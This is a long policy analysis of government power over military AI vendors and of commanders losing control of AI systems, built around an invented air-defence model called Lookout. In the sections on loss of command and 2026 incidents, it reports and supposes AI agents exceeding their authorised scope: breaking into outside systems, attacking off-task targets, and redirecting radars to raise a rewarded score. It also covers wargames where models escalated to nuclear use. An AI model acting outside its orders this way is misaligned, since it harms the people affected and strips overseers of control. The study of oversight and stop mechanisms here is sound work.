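A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 2031 but limit the president's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, two months after Hegseth's threat. The new condition might not have stopped him, because a president can declare a national emergency without first asking Congress. But the government would have had to state publicly what emergency required Claude without its two limits.

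### Can the government order a company to train a different model?

The government's case depends on how far its demand departs from what the company already sells. The smallest departure would be a demand for the same model without the usage policy. The government could argue that the product has not changed, since the weights are identical, and that the allocation power lets it set conditions. This argument is quite strong for Claude Gov, whose two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could reply that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. The Commerce Department's rules also let a company reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power may favour the government slightly, though neither side has a certain case.

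The government might instead demand a copy of the weights so that its own engineers could retrain them. The Act's definition of materials includes products and related technical information, which might cover weights. The default rules allow a company to refuse orders for an item it does not supply, and a company that sells only a hosted service would argue that it does not supply weights. That argument would be weaker for a company that had already given weights to some government contractors.

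An order to train a new model is the hardest to justify. The government's best argument starts from the Act's purpose. A country preparing for war needs factories to make things they did not make in peacetime, so a law that covered only existing products would be of little help. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency hold that they can require companies to make products they do not already make. In March 2020 President Trump used the Act to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators, which it had never sold. The Act's definition of services also mentions the development of a critical technology item, and the government could describe retraining that way.

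No court had to decide whether the government could overcome a real refusal in the ventilator case, because General Motors was already preparing to make the ventilators with a partner that had a working design. Courthouse News cites an expert who says that no government has ever used the Act to make a company supply something the company considers unsafe. Such an order would therefore lack a precedent, though it could still be legal.

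The case against compulsion rests mainly on the wording of the Defense Production Act. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein quotes, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. Under the major questions doctrine, courts have also grown sceptical of officials who claim very large powers under vague laws. The government can answer that the Act is openly a law about directing industry. This is a good reply to the claim that Congress never intended compulsion, but it does not establish how far the power to compel extends.

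Another American statute gives some support to Baker's reading. In wartime, or when war is imminent, it lets the president order from a supplier the types of product it usually makes or is "capable of" making. Congress therefore knew how to write a duty that extends beyond existing products. The statute would also give the government a stronger argument in an actual war, though a vendor might dispute that a law written for factories covers training a model.

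The closest comparison in technology is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that helps courts enforce their orders. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help because the government was asking for a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The Defense Production Act gives the government a firmer basis because it expressly authorises compulsion, but judges might be equally reluctant to make a company build something it opposes.

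Forced training could also raise a free-speech problem. If choosing what a model will refuse is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of articles, an order to change what it refuses might compel the company to express views it rejects. The government could answer that only officials see the answers of a model on a classified network, and that nobody would take them as the company's opinions. The Supreme Court treated some automated selection of content as protected speech in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), but several justices questioned how far that protection should extend. It is uncertain whether a company's free-speech argument would succeed for a military model.

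On the statute alone, the narrower reading seems better for a new model that the company considers unsafe. Changes to an existing model are harder to classify. Switching off a separate filter is close to supplying the same product with a different setting, while further training to remove a refusal is closer to making a new product, because it changes the weights.

Even if a government won in court, an unwilling company could train the model badly without openly disobeying, because training involves many choices about data and methods. Its best engineers could also resign. If the model was bad, the department would have to test whether the task was difficult or the people who trained it had not tried, which is much harder than checking a compelled shipment of steel.

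### Seizing a model

The United States could also try to take the weights and pay for them. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause, so a company would probably have a claim if the government seized its secret weights.

Even if the government pays compensation, it needs legal authority to seize property. Title II of the original Defense Production Act authorized it to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to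 seize them.

A president who seized an AI company's data centre would face the same objection unless he could cite another statute, such as a wartime one. If he succeeded, the government would immediately have a working model that its engineers could retrain. But it might not have the training data, the software tools or the people who knew where the model tended to fail. Seizure is therefore better for keeping an existing system running than for obtaining its successor.

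### Essential supplier or security risk?

When Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic's help, he also threatened to exclude the company as a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the two threats contradicted each other and were a negotiating tactic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later treated the contradiction as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage.

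The two claims about Anthropic could both be true, because an unreliable supplier is more dangerous to a buyer that depends on it. A country that buys most of its gas from one hostile supplier may need the gas and have good reason to fear the supplier. Similarly, the department could have needed Claude for current operations and distrusted the company's next model.

The remedies conflict more sharply, because excluding a supplier's products reduces dependence on it, while compelling it to produce more increases that dependence. An order to retrain Claude would have been especially odd, because the department would have had to put into service a new model trained by a company that it did not trust and that was angry with it.

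Compelling a vendor to continue service is easier to defend during a short transition. The government can reasonably say it needs a supplier for six months while it installs a replacement, even if it wants nothing from that supplier afterwards. The compulsion also has an end date, and it can be limited to models the department has already tested. When Trump announced the ban in February, he told Anthropic to "be helpful" during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences", but he did not name a law that would require the company's help. By then, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

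The threats may have been useful to the government even if they were inconsistent. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court, only to make the threat credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Anthropic kept its two limits, but a smaller vendor that could not afford to lose its government business or fight two lawsuits might have given in.

### Emergency powers in Britain

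Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers some powers that the United States let lapse. In an emergency, which can include a war that threatens serious damage to the country's security, ministers can make regulations to requisition property, with or without compensation. The regulations can also require a person or organisation to carry out a function. On their face, these powers could cover taking a copy of a model and ordering its developer to keep it running.

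The Act has stricter limits on time and necessity than the American one. The measure must be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing law must be inadequate. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. No government has used these powers, not even during the COVID-19 pandemic. A minister could argue that the words about carrying out a function cover retraining, but a month is a short time to train, test and install a new model.

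British ministers also have power only over what is within British jurisdiction. They could requisition a model's weights stored in a data centre near London, but could not make engineers in California train the next version. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company, could receive conflicting demands from the British and American governments.

A foreign customer may also lose a service because the vendor's own government has claimed it. In April 2020, after President Trump used the Defense Production Act to obtain face masks from 3M, his administration asked the company to stop exporting American-made masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected, and the two sides agreed that the exports could continue. An American priority order for computing capacity could similarly interrupt service to an allied ministry that used an American vendor's hosted model. Even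 if the vendor wanted to keep serving the ministry, it might have no spare capacity. A ministry with the weights and its own computers would not lose service this way, although it might still have to wait for the next version.

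## What happens when the system acts outside its orders?

A commander can lose control of a military AI system even if the vendor and the government agree about everything. Loss of command means that the responsible commander can no longer direct or stop the system, whatever the cause. Sometimes the software is at fault, and sometimes it works as its makers intended but the people around it have stopped supervising it.

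Suppose the ministry in the invented case has Lookout start directing radars as well as ranking threats. Every two seconds, Lookout sends the radars in the northern air-defence sector a new instruction on which part of the sky to watch. Its orders limit it to these radars. Lookout still cannot fire a weapon, but a radar pointing the wrong way may miss an aircraft.

### Four routes to loss of command

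*The system exceeds its authorised scope.* Lookout might start redirecting radars in the southern sector, perhaps because this improves a tracking score that its training rewarded. The commander would find out from logged instructions that match no order, or from a southern officer calling to ask who had moved the radars. The call may well come first, because tracking in the north could look better than usual and staff seldom investigate good results. If the ministry logs only instructions to northern radars, the commander's records will contain no trace of those sent south.

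*Operators defer to the system under time pressure.* In the earlier example, retraining left the staff with about 500 false alarms to check. An officer who had to clear them all in one eight-hour shift would have less than a minute for each. The commander would see calm staff who handled alarms quickly and rarely disagreed with Lookout. Deference would show up in the figures as approvals that took only a few seconds and a rejection rate that fell as the workload rose. To test for it, the commander could plant false alarms and count how many the staff accepted.

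Soldiers deferred to machines long before language models existed. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

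Commanders value AI partly for its speed, which makes careful checking harder. General Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the 2026 conflict with Iran that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. He also said that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of force. But people can be legally responsible for a decision and still have too little time to find a mistake in it.

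*Nobody knows who may stop Lookout.* The commander orders a halt, and the duty officer calls the integrator's administrators. They want written approval from the procurement office, which asks whether the vendor has agreed. Each call seems reasonable to the commander, but Lookout keeps moving radars throughout.

Two American bills deal with the power to stop a system. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Coons's office describes one that would require human oversight of AI-enabled autonomous weapons, including a manual override until a system reaches a threshold of reliability. Removing the override at that point would be risky, because even a reliable system can fail, and its operators may by then be out of practice. The other bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according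 to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would do little to stop a model running on an isolated military network.

*The force depends on the system too much to switch it off.* Here the commander knows who can stop Lookout, and the switch works, but nobody dares to use it. The signs appear well before a crisis. Staff keep postponing maintenance, every exercise assumes that Lookout is running, and the younger officers have never directed a radar by hand. The Pentagon had a milder form of this problem when it kept using Claude for months after declaring it a security risk. A commander can measure the dependence by switching the system off for an hour in peacetime and watching what happens.

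One problem can also hide another. Officers who approve everything Lookout proposes are unlikely to notice when it exceeds its scope.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Evidence that AI systems exceed their scope comes mainly from the companies that make them. It concerns agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

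In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. These disclosures concern tests by the companies, not systems under military command.

The incidents that companies have disclosed show that capable models can do things nobody asked for. They are not enough to calculate how often a military system would do so, because that requires knowing both how many times the system exceeded its orders and how many times it had the opportunity. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, so their disclosures give a partial count of the first and no count of the second.

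Some tests produce a rate, but it applies only to the conditions of the test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation and found that it attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra, and testers usually choose tasks likely to expose a fault. Lookout would have different permissions, different instructions and retrained weights. The 29.2 per cent could be far too high for a system that can reach only radars, or too low for one that retraining had made less restrained. The gap between the two models is more useful to a buyer, because it is a good reason not to assume that a newer version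 will stay within its orders as well as the old one did.

### Models in simulated crises

If officers defer to a model in a crisis, what the model tends to recommend matters a great deal. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested this with three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear power and played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

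On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Neither model saw the other's choice before making its own. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

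The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The first three columns of figures below give the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a level, and the last two exclude games the model played against itself.

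| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threat | Strategic nuclear war | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that its training made it less likely to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat outweighed this effect. He cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change.

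Payne summarises two earlier experiments with similar results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

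#### Why the games are poor forecasts

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action normally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Most threats of a strategic strike gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were warned that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and told that success required decisive nuclear action, so a model that struck first was following its briefing.

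The simulation also made the games more violent by adding accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Three games involved a strategic nuclear war, and in two of them an accident had escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose such a war deliberately. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only escalate an action, and that the totals for each model's behaviour include the 46 accidents it counts.

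According to the same post, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions. This is consistent with the 95 per cent in the headlines, which is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike. An average game had about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each action had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 per cent of games would contain at least one (1 − 0.9^31). Real choices in a game are not independent, but the calculation shows how much the figure depends on whether one counts actions or games.

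The strongest criticism comes from *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, by two wargame specialists, Panda and Reddie (2026). They argue that armed forces use wargames to study how people decide under pressure, so a game without people produces data about language models, not human conflict. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because published work on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve much more than on backing down, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on those texts would miss the doubts that officials express in private. Panda and Reddie admit that this explanation is uncertain.

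Their objection rules out reading the 95 per cent as the chance of nuclear use in a real crisis, but it does less to weaken a narrower worry about the advice models give. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody was giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models were already advising human strategists. For that use, an army needs data about models, though it should collect them from its own system. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI can help analysts map the ways a crisis might develop, and that it should not be judged on how well it predicts. A model that never proposes a concession would leave out some of the most important ways a crisis could develop.

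The study covered only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its results cannot predict what Lookout would recommend. They do suggest that the ministry should test Lookout both in an unhurried exercise and with instructions that say time is running out, because its advice may differ.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China had never said this before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The statement is not a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to check what the other does. It was unclear whether further talks or action would follow, according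 to a Reuters report cited in Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions*.

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already gone further, committing the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. The statement with Xi mentions only the decision, so a country could keep to it while letting software select which warnings its leader sees.

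Warnings can matter as much as the final order. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were incoming. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. He had no authority to launch missiles, but his report influenced what his superiors believed. An officer who had learned to trust the system might have passed the false warning on, and a human would still have decided whether to launch.

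Two American senators have proposed bills to put the commitment into law. MeriTalk reports that Adam Schiff's HALO Act would make law an existing Pentagon policy against removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch. Neither bill had become law when MeriTalk described them in June 2026. A statute would be harder to reverse than a policy, but it would bind only the United States.

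### Who can find the fault?

The split in knowledge between the vendor and the ministry matters most when something goes wrong. To find out why Lookout moved the southern radars, engineers would need the reports it received, its exact weights and instructions, and knowledge of how the vendor originally trained it. The ministry has all of these except the last.

The ministry could send its logs to the vendor, but the logs would reveal where its radars are and what those radars cannot see. It could instead invite the vendor's engineers to work at the site, if any had the necessary security clearance. The vendor could also try to reproduce the fault on its own copy of Waybill with invented radar data, but this would fail if the ministry's retraining had caused the fault.

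A vendor that runs the model as a service sees much more, but it may lack the context to interpret what it sees. Its staff could read an instruction to a southern radar without knowing that an officer had authorised the move by telephone ten minutes earlier. They might stop a system that was obeying its orders, or fail to stop one that was acting outside them.

### Stopping before diagnosing

Lookout sends 30 instructions a minute. Suppose it exceeds its scope and sends one in 20 of them to a southern radar. An officer at the site can disconnect it within a minute, after one or two such instructions. The vendor, working from whatever the ministry is willing to share, needs six hours to find the cause, and Lookout would send about 540 in that time if it stayed connected.

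| Time until Lookout stops | Instructions sent | Sent to southern radars |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 30 | 1 or 2 |
| Ten minutes | 300 | 15 |
| One hour | 1,800 | 90 |
| Six hours | 10,800 | 540 |

If the ministry waits for the diagnosis before it stops Lookout, the system sends 360 times as many instructions as it would if the officer at the site stopped it. The officer needs to know only that Lookout is moving radars it has no authority to move, not why the fault occurred.

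The times in the table start from the first wrong instruction. If nobody notices the fault for 20 minutes, Lookout will have sent 600 instructions before the officer reaches for the switch, and 630 by the time it stops. Halving the time needed to notice would avoid 300 instructions, compared with 15 for halving the time needed to stop Lookout. Having more people watch would not solve the problem, because an officer who took 30 seconds to check an instruction could examine only one in 15. A separate program that blocked every instruction to a southern radar would be much faster, provided that somebody had foreseen this fault.

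Stopping Lookout also causes problems. In the rest of the six hours it would have sent another 10,770 instructions, mostly sound ones, and the staff now have to direct the radars by hand. A force that has practised this can manage with fewer changes of direction, but without practice it may have a worse view of the sky than it had with a faulty Lookout. Its commander will then be tempted to switch the system back on before anyone understands the fault. The ministry could reduce these problems by cutting only the link to the radars.

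### Reporting incidents to the Pentagon

A bill in the US Senate would require large suppliers to report behaviour of this kind to the Pentagon. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

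The bill covers companies that have or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. An integrator could therefore have to report even if it did little research of its own.

Much of the bill concerns spying and theft, but the required reports would also cover past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Suppliers would have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven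 days of discovering that the issue was material.

These deadlines are much too long to help a commander stop anything. At one action every two seconds, Lookout would send 129,600 instructions in 72 hours and 302,400 in seven days. Reports could still help other units that use the same model avoid the fault.

A larger weakness is that the bill puts the duty to report on the supplier, which may never learn what happened. If Lookout ran on an isolated American network, its vendor would have nothing to report until the department told it about the southern radars. The vendor would also decide, at least at first, whether a fault was material, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it wasn't. The bill is better suited to faults a company finds in its own tests, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

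A measure in the House of Representatives would create a programme inside the Pentagon to identify, analyse and correct failures in the department's AI systems, including those that arise from how people and machines work together. The House included it in the defence authorisation bill that it passed on 22 July, according to *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026), published by her office. A law firm's alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), noted that an early version provided for protected disclosures but left other details vague.

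The House programme could record problems that no vendor would see, such as an officer approving every alarm in three seconds. The Senate bill could add what the vendor knows about the model. If Congress passed both, the department would still have to connect the two sets of reports and show the vendor's engineers enough of the military ones for them to recognise a fault they had seen before.

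## What can the two sides settle before the sale?

Before a sale, neither side depends on the other and both can still walk away, so a vendor and a ministry can agree on matters that would be much harder to settle in a crisis. Nine contract terms would cover most of the disputes in the Waybill case. The integrator should sign them too, because its separate contracts might omit some of them.

### Nine terms to agree in advance

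The vendor would list the uses it had tested, with the error rates and known weaknesses for each. Waybill's list would have one entry, logistics planning. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require similar documents before the Pentagon used AI for "high-consequence" work such as recommending targets. The list should state that it does not forbid any use. Otherwise, the ministry could fairly call it a usage policy.

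Either side would have to give notice before changing the model's weights, purpose, type of data, connected tools or setting, and the changed system would need new tests before use. A notice need not reveal secrets; the ministry can say that it is moving Waybill from logistics to air-defence warning without saying where its radars are. The term also needs an emergency exception, which a named official would have to sign. Congress may press for faster deployment. A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* adopted Hegseth's 30-day target for new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms but kept existing testing rules.

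A version record would give each set of weights a permanent number, whatever name the ministry used, and list its fingerprint, its origin, who made the change and any unresolved warnings. A secretly retrained model would not match any entry, so an auditor would know that the weights had changed, but not how. The House draft would also create a registry of version histories, but only for platforms that serve several parts of the department, so it would not cover a system built for one mission, like Lookout.

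The contract would name the office that may stop the system. That office would have someone on duty on every shift who could stop it without anyone else's permission. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, proposes that city contracts name the office that may pause or terminate a system. Gillibrand's bill would require the accountable official to have the "practical ability" to stop the system as well as the authority. An officer at the site can stop the system within a minute, while diagnosing a problem may take hours. The vendor would have the right to warn that officer directly but no means of stopping the system.

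For emergencies, the vendor would keep a few engineers with security clearances and promise a response time. The parties have to arrange this early, since the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic.

If either side ended the relationship, the vendor would keep supporting the current version for a minimum period. Six months is a reasonable starting point for a system that other software depends on. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that some of their members would need at least that long to replace Claude. They said many members had found no viable substitute for some tasks and often could not tell which code in their products Claude had written. The associations supported Anthropic and had an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the Pentagon also needed months to remove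 Claude. The term should also protect integrators because, according to the brief, the Pentagon gave itself 180 days but pressed contractors to start complying within days or weeks.

If the vendor ran the model as a service, an independent custodian would hold an encrypted copy of the weights and the software needed to run them. The ministry would receive both if the vendor went bankrupt or stopped support early. If the model ran on an isolated network, the ministry would already have the weights, so the custodian would hold the original version and the vendor's test records as evidence. Congress has considered a related problem with ordinary equipment. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants contractors to justify restrictions on technical data, and would let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions. But the House committee's chair, Mike Rogers, doubts that major right-to-repair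 reforms will reach the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

An indemnity would make each party cover the harm caused by its own changes, as far as the law on government indemnities allows. The vendor would cover harm from the delivered model in its listed uses, and the ministry would cover harm from its retraining and from any unlisted use. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that dividing liability this way by contract cannot change the legal role that the AI Act gives a party.

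Finally, both sides would choose an arbiter who has a security clearance and technical advisers and who would have to rule within 24 hours. The arbiter would answer narrow questions, such as whether a change needs new tests, and would have no say over the operation itself. Gillibrand's bill covers testing and stop authority but doesn't provide for an arbiter or a custodian.

| Term | Who bears the cost | What it cannot enforce | Who might refuse, and why |
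|---|---|---|---|
| Tested uses | Vendor, which will try to recover it in the price | It cannot stop the ministry from trying an untested use | Vendor: a list of weaknesses would help competitors and claimants |
| Notice and new tests | Whoever makes the change | It cannot reveal a change that nobody reports | Ministry: tests delay urgent work |
| Version record | Mostly the ministry | It cannot show what an unrecorded change did | Ministry: an enemy could learn from a stolen record |
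| Stop authority | Ministry trains the staff; integrator builds the switch | It cannot make a hesitant officer act | Vendor: it may want a switch too |
| Cleared staff | Ministry | It cannot keep an engineer from resigning | Vendor: its engineers' work could make it liable |
| Transition period | Ministry pays for the service; vendor cannot leave at once | It cannot override an order from the vendor's government | Vendor: it might have to support a use it opposes |
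| Custody of weights | Ministry | It cannot supply the next version | Vendor: it could not undo a leak |
| Indemnity | Whoever made the change | It cannot bind injured people | Ministry: it cannot predict the bill |
| Arbiter | Both, equally | It cannot command an officer | Ministry: an outsider would see secrets. Vendor: the government controls the arbiter's clearance |

Negotiating all this takes time, and the trade associations' brief contains a good argument against doing it for every purchase. For more than thirty years, US law has required agencies to buy commercial technology where practicable, partly to avoid long negotiations and expensive tests. Nine special terms would be excessive for software that drafts routine letters, and small vendors might not be able to afford them. The terms are easier to justify for a system whose failure could kill someone.

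### Replaceable models behind a state-owned layer

While these terms would make a supplier easier to depend on, Wei and Shu want to make it easier to replace. In their design, vendors supply the models and the state controls everything else. The system labels incoming data by source and reliability, then passes it to one or more models, which return summaries, rankings or options in a standard format, but never commands. State-owned software assigns each task to a model, applies the state's own limits and sends doubtful or serious cases to a person. Only an authorised official can turn the result into action.

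The table applies their six elements of state control to Lookout.

| What the state controls | Example |
|---|---|
| Which outputs may inform which actions | A ranking may lead to a warning but not directly to a launch |
| How tasks pass between models | Reports that confuse one model go to another |
| Which version runs | The ministry can go back to last month's weights |
| What the system refuses | The ministry's software blocks instructions to radars outside the sector |
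| What the logs record | Each entry gives the version, the input and any human correction |
| Who gives final approval | The duty commander signs each warning |

Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. To answer yes, the ministry would need a second model or a way to work without any model. The paper is conceptual, as they acknowledge, and reports no experiments. They also keep the internal methods of their larger system secret, so outsiders cannot test that system. The paper therefore gives no evidence that an army could change models this way without a serious loss of performance.

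Replacing one model with another is difficult because their scores can mean different things even when they use the same scale. Suppose Lookout and its spare both score radar tracks from 0 to 100, and staff check every track above 90. Out of 99,999 harmless tracks, Lookout gives about 100 a score above 90, and the spare gives about 500 a score that high. If the ministry switched overnight, its staff would have five times as many false alarms to check. It could raise the spare's threshold until the false alarms fell to 100, but the spare might then miss more real attacks. The ministry would have to find a good threshold in peacetime, and find it again whenever either model changed.

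Testing costs more when a system uses several models. With three models in sequence and one spare for each, there are eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2). With two spares for each, there are 27. One combination may fail even if another has tested well, so the ministry would probably test a few and forbid the rest.

The state-owned layer also cannot remove a refusal that a vendor has trained into a model. It can send the request to another model, but that model may refuse too. Somebody has to build and maintain the layer, and if an integrator does, the ministry may become as dependent on the integrator as it was on the vendor. A tested spare is still probably worth the cost for a warning system, whose sudden loss could be disastrous.

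### Three ways to set the limits on use

The state could decide every lawful use itself. The best argument for this is that the state answers for military operations, and a refusal during one could cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found this fear reasonable, partly because of Claude's past refusals. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those refusals. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* describes similar fears that contractors could shut off missile defences sold by subscription. In response, an annual defence bill reserved some missile-defence work for federal employees and the armed forces.

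Grogan compares the Pentagon's position on Anthropic with the standard Washington applied to Huawei and Kaspersky. The comparison is weak because Huawei is Chinese and Kaspersky is Russian, and Washington feared that hostile governments could use them.

The main failure of state control is that the state judges the legality of its own actions, often in secret.

The vendor could instead keep a few fixed limits. Seventeen former national security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, defended vendors' safeguards in a brief to the D.C. Circuit in October 2026. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon could designate it a supply chain risk over any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A commander can also take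 a limit into account when planning if the vendor has announced it in advance. But such a limit lasts only until the government finds another supplier, as the Pentagon soon did.

If the legislature set the limits, they would apply to every vendor, and voters could see them. Gillibrand's bill would ban most autonomous weapons and most use of AI to track or profile people in the United States, the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Like the Pentagon's directive, it would make an exception for supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles, so an officer whose base was under attack by drones could use such a weapon without a company's permission.

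For other autonomous weapons, the defense secretary could ask Congress to approve a named system for a stated mission. Any approval would expire after three years. Members would have 30 days to introduce a resolution, and a committee could hold it for 20 more, so it might take 50 days to reach a vote. That timetable is sensible for buying a weapon but much too slow for changing how one is used in a crisis.

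The main problem with this approach is that it is slow. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate had not taken up its own version by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the work would start again under Democratic committee chairs. Congress can act, though, as it did in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which gave it more oversight of autonomous weapons and access to the department's legal analysis, as Lawfare reported.

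Congress could combine the approaches by banning a few uses and leaving the rest to the department. Vendors would still publish their test results as technical advice, but they would have no veto.

### The Waybill case, hour by hour

Suppose the ministry, the vendor and the integrator had agreed to all nine terms. The ministry gives notice before retraining Waybill for air defence. The vendor replies that it has never tested Waybill on radar records and that the model invents details when data are sparse. The crisis begins while the ministry is still testing Lookout, and an official signs the emergency exception.

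At hour 0, Lookout starts ranking live reports. The duty commander has already read the vendor's warning, because the version record lists it under Lookout's number.

*Hour 2.* The vendor tells the arbiter that the ministry is misusing the exception. Lookout keeps running because the contract leaves it to the commander to decide whether it runs.

*Hour 3.* Because of the warning about sparse data, the commander tells officers to rank tracks with few radar returns by hand.

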